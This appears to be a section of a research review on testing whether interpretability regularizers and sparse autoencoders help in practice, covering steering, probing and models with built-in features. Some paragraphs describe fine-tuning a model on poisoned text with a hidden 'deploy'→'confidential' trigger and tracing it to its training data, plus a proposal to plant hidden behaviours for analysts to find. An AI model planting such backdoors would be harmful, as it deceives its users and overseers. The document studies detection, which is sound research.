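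The transfer also doesn't show that dense models average brackets in the same way. They could, for instance, fail on long nested lists because such lists were rare in training. A better test would look for a quantity inside the dense model that falls as the list gets longer, then check whether raising it corrects the answer.

Gao and colleagues also used sparse models to change a dense one. They trained each sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the sparse model and an existing dense model at every layer. In one sparse model, they edited a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, then used the bridges to apply the edit to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker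 effect. These edits would be better evidence for sparse training if they were more precise than edits along a direction computed from the dense model itself, such as the difference between its average activations on single-quoted and double-quoted strings.

### Interpretability scores and steering success

Steering is easier to test on a large scale because a language model can judge the results. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B), with five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. They computed an automated interpretability score for each SAE, then steered the model with 100 of its latents. The judge rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the intended concept ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The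 steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. The score is zero if any rating is zero, so steering that adds the concept but turns the text into gibberish earns nothing.

Wang and colleagues compared every pair of SAEs and measured how often the interpretability and steering scores agreed on which was better. The resulting correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the higher interpretability score steered better in about 65% of pairs.

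Some of this correlation may exist only because sparsity affects both scores. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, the correlation was 0.54, but at an L0 of about 520 it was −0.22. The average over groups with equal L0 was 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36. If researchers compare a regularized model with its baseline at different levels of sparsity, both scores could therefore improve because of the difference in sparsity rather than the regularizer.

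Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This at least doubled the average steering score on each model, although the best average was only 0.399 out of 2. They kept the group of latents that steered best for each SAE, which probably exaggerates the improvement. After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. However, the interpretability score still described the whole SAE, so the result doesn't show that a readable latent steers no better than an unreadable one.

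Steering can also improve while the average interpretability score barely moves. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of the SAE itself:

$$\lambda_w\left(\|W_E\|^2 + \|W_D\|^2\right)$$

Training kept the columns of the decoder $W_D$ at a fixed length, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder $W_E$. On Pythia-70M, steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it.

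The improvement looks smaller once we include the latents that the experimenters left out. They sampled 300 active latents from each SAE and tried each one on three prompts. All 300 from the ordinary SAE had valid descriptions, but 115 from the penalized SAE did not, and these were excluded because the judge had no concept to look for. That left 57 successes in 900 trials (6.3%) for the ordinary SAE and 72 in 555 (13.0%) for the penalized SAE. If latents without a description count as failures, the penalized SAE's rate drops to 72 in 900 (8.0%), and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

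The penalty also reduced the number of active latents from 16,384 to 1,699. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE of about that size would give most of the benefit, but they didn't train one. Within each SAE, the rank correlation between a latent's interpretability score and how well it steered the model was weak, at 0.06 without the penalty and 0.14 with it.

Both studies varied the SAE, not the language model's training. They are good evidence that an SAE's average interpretability score can't replace a steering test, but they don't show how the score and the steering results would change if a regularizer altered the language model's activations.

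### Competition from simple supervised methods

Even if a regularizer makes SAE latents more useful, the gain has little practical value if a simpler method does the same job better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that read SAE latents with five kinds that read a language model's activations directly, including logistic regression, on 113 classification tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines.

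To avoid choosing methods by their test results, one study simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data for each task, then uses it on separate test data. The study compared the test results with and without SAE classifiers among the available methods. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. When training examples were scarce or one class was rare, the practitioner chose SAE classifiers on up to 40 tasks, but on average they still didn't help. In direct comparisons, SAE classifiers did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

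*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several misleading early results that favoured SAEs until the team found a stronger baseline. It also warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Their SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompts, which was partly why the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

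The main negative result for steering came from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model to include a concept worked much better than SAE steering or fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA).

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this finding. They argue that the latents in AxBench had poor labels, so they made new labels from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic. A latent active mostly on posts tagged "baseball", for example, got that label. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. On several sites, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though below prompting.

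The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, while the SAEs were steered towards the new ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because their labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Still, SAE steering came close to prompting when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the concept appeared in the output, and simpler labels alone can't easily explain that result.

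On another benchmark, which measures control over a model's output language, a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, and one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap.

Decomposition can still be useful despite these results. A dictionary may reveal a concept that nobody was looking for, which a supervised method can't do because it needs labelled examples of the concept. But, as with k-sparse probing scores, developers of a regularizer should also run the simple method on both models to check whether any gain is due to the SAE.

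### Features built into the model

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, July 2026) tests a model that needs no separate SAE. Before each MLP, a bottleneck rewrites the activations as a sum of 48 feature directions from a fixed set of tens of thousands. Most directions are patterns of equal-sized positive and negative numbers, which the model computes from the feature's index using the parity (odd or even) of selected binary digits. Any two directions are nearly at right angles. Training doesn't change the directions, but it determines what each feature represents. The MLP can't use anything that the 48 selected features leave out.

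The retrieval task tests whether these features can be used to trace a behaviour to its training data. Mack and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of the model on text with the word "deploy" followed by "confidential" inserted in 1,024 places, and the model learned to produce the second word after the first. They then mixed 100 of the altered documents with 12,800 ordinary ones. Given a new text containing "deploy", they ranked all the documents by the similarity of their features to the new text's, and counted the altered documents among the top 100. A random ranking would have a precision of about 0.8% (the paper gives 0.078%, too low by a factor of ten).

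The built-in features did about as well as SAE features overall, and especially well in some later layers. The built-in features, SAE features and raw activations all found more altered documents when the query contained the trigger word, but all three had low precision. The built-in features are more practical because they come with the model, while Mack and colleagues had to train a separate SAE for each of its 12 layers.

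However, they trained those SAEs on the same fine-tuned model, so the experiment compares two ways of reading a regularized model. It can't show that the model is easier to use than its baseline. To test that, they would have to train a dense model on the same altered text and then train SAEs on it. A keyword search that gives more weight to rare words would be another useful comparison, because "deploy" appears in both the queries and the altered documents.

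Other tests in the paper do include dense models with nearly the same loss. In one, the experimenters edited a few features to change the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she" after an occupation. This took fewer edits with the built-in features than with SAEs on the dense model. But one edit to the bottleneck could replace one feature with another, which would take two edits in an SAE because each edit changed the activation of only one latent.

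In the steering test, Mack and colleagues also used a different method for each model, steering the bottleneck model at every layer and the dense model at one, because they found that these worked best. The highest concept ratings, on a scale from 0 to 2, were about 0.23 for the bottleneck model and 0.18 for the dense model, and the bottleneck model's text stayed more fluent as steering became stronger. Choosing the best method for each model is reasonable, but steering the dense model at several layers with the same total amount of tuning would make the comparison clearer.

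The model with built-in features did better at editing and steering but worse on automated interpretability, where its features scored 0.796, compared with 0.859 for TopK SAEs and 0.891 for Matryoshka SAEs on the dense model. A developer who looked only at this score would have rejected this model. Mack and colleagues estimate that it needs 8 to 14 times as much training as a dense model to reach the same ability.

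### How a test of practical use can be gamed

Choosing tasks after seeing the features is the easiest way to get a good result. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that best matched an existing latent, which is a fair way to show that an SAE contains some useful latents. But in a comparison of two models, the same procedure could favour a model with 50 excellent latents and thousands of useless ones. Gao and colleagues chose their three circuits because they looked simple, so we can't infer from the bracket prediction how often an ordinary circuit would lead to a correct prediction.

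A regularizer can also make a model easier to predict from its behavior alone. If the regularized model always closes lists with one bracket, anyone who has seen a few examples can predict its answers, and an explanation of its circuits doesn't help them. The test therefore has to measure how much looking inside the model improves people's predictions.

The scale of the activations also affects steering. If a regularizer halves every activation, a steering vector of length 5 becomes twice as large relative to them, so steering at a fixed strength may seem to work better. Researchers should try a range of strengths on each model and compare results at strengths that harm performance on unrelated text equally.

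Reconstruction errors can have a similar effect. If an experimenter edits some latents and gives the model the SAE's new output, the result includes both the edit and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. A model with a better reconstruction would then suffer less damage from every edit, even if its latents were no more precise. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to avoid this by adding only the change to the original activations:

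$$x' = x + W_D(h' - h)$$

Here $h$ contains the latents' original activations and $h'$ the edited ones. If $h' = h$, then $x$ does not change, however poor the reconstruction is.

### A preregistered comparison

Preregistration means publishing the tasks, measurements and analysis before collecting results. None of the studies above ran a preregistered comparison of a regularized model and its baseline, but their weaknesses suggest how to design one.

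The experimenters would train perhaps ten pairs of models with matched loss. People who haven't seen any of the models' features would write a long list of tasks and remove those that one model in a pair performs much better than the other. They would then draw eight tasks at random and write new test inputs for each, including some that are unusually long or contain distractions.

Each analyst would study only one model from a pair on a given task, for a fixed time and with the same choice of tools. The bracket case shows why the same analyst shouldn't study both, since someone who had learned about averaging from the sparse model could have used it to predict the dense model's mistakes. At one day per model per task, ten pairs and eight tasks would take 160 days of work. Language models could do some of the analysis, as long as both models in a pair got the same amount of this help.

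Analysts would then estimate how likely the model is to give a certain answer on each test input. The Brier score measures the error of such estimates:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and perfect prediction scores 0. Other people would make the same predictions after spending equal time with the model's inputs and outputs but not its internals. Here are some invented results:

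| | Regularized model | Baseline model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error without access to internals | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Error with access to internals | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Improvement | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Analysts with access to the internals predict the regularized model better, at 0.12 against 0.15. But access helped them slightly less than it helped with the baseline, so these results give no evidence that the regularized model is easier to decompose. (There was also less error left to remove, so the tasks should be hard enough to leave room for improvement on both models.)

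The same analysts would propose edits, such as making the model treat single-quoted strings as double-quoted without affecting how it closes brackets. They would tune each edit on validation inputs and test it on new ones, keeping side effects within a limit set in advance. For comparison, the experimenters would make the same change to both models with a direction computed from labelled examples. If the analysts used SAEs, some would unknowingly get one of the partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues used as controls. If those analysts did equally well, the result could not be credited to the trained dictionary.

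The plan would also fix the main outcome, the random seeds and every setting of the scores in advance. In Chanin's audit, probing with one latent and probing with ten tended to rank similar SAEs in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4, so someone who chose the setting after seeing the results could often choose which SAE scored higher. The analysis would treat each pair of models as one observation, however many test inputs it had. Tasks on which an analyst found no explanation would count as failures and stay in the average.

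A final part could test discovery, where supervised methods have the least advantage. The experimenters would plant several hidden behaviours, like the response to "deploy", in both models and count how many the analysts found without knowing what to look for. Both models would need to learn the behaviours equally reliably, because a response is easier to find if it follows its trigger every time than if it does so half the time.
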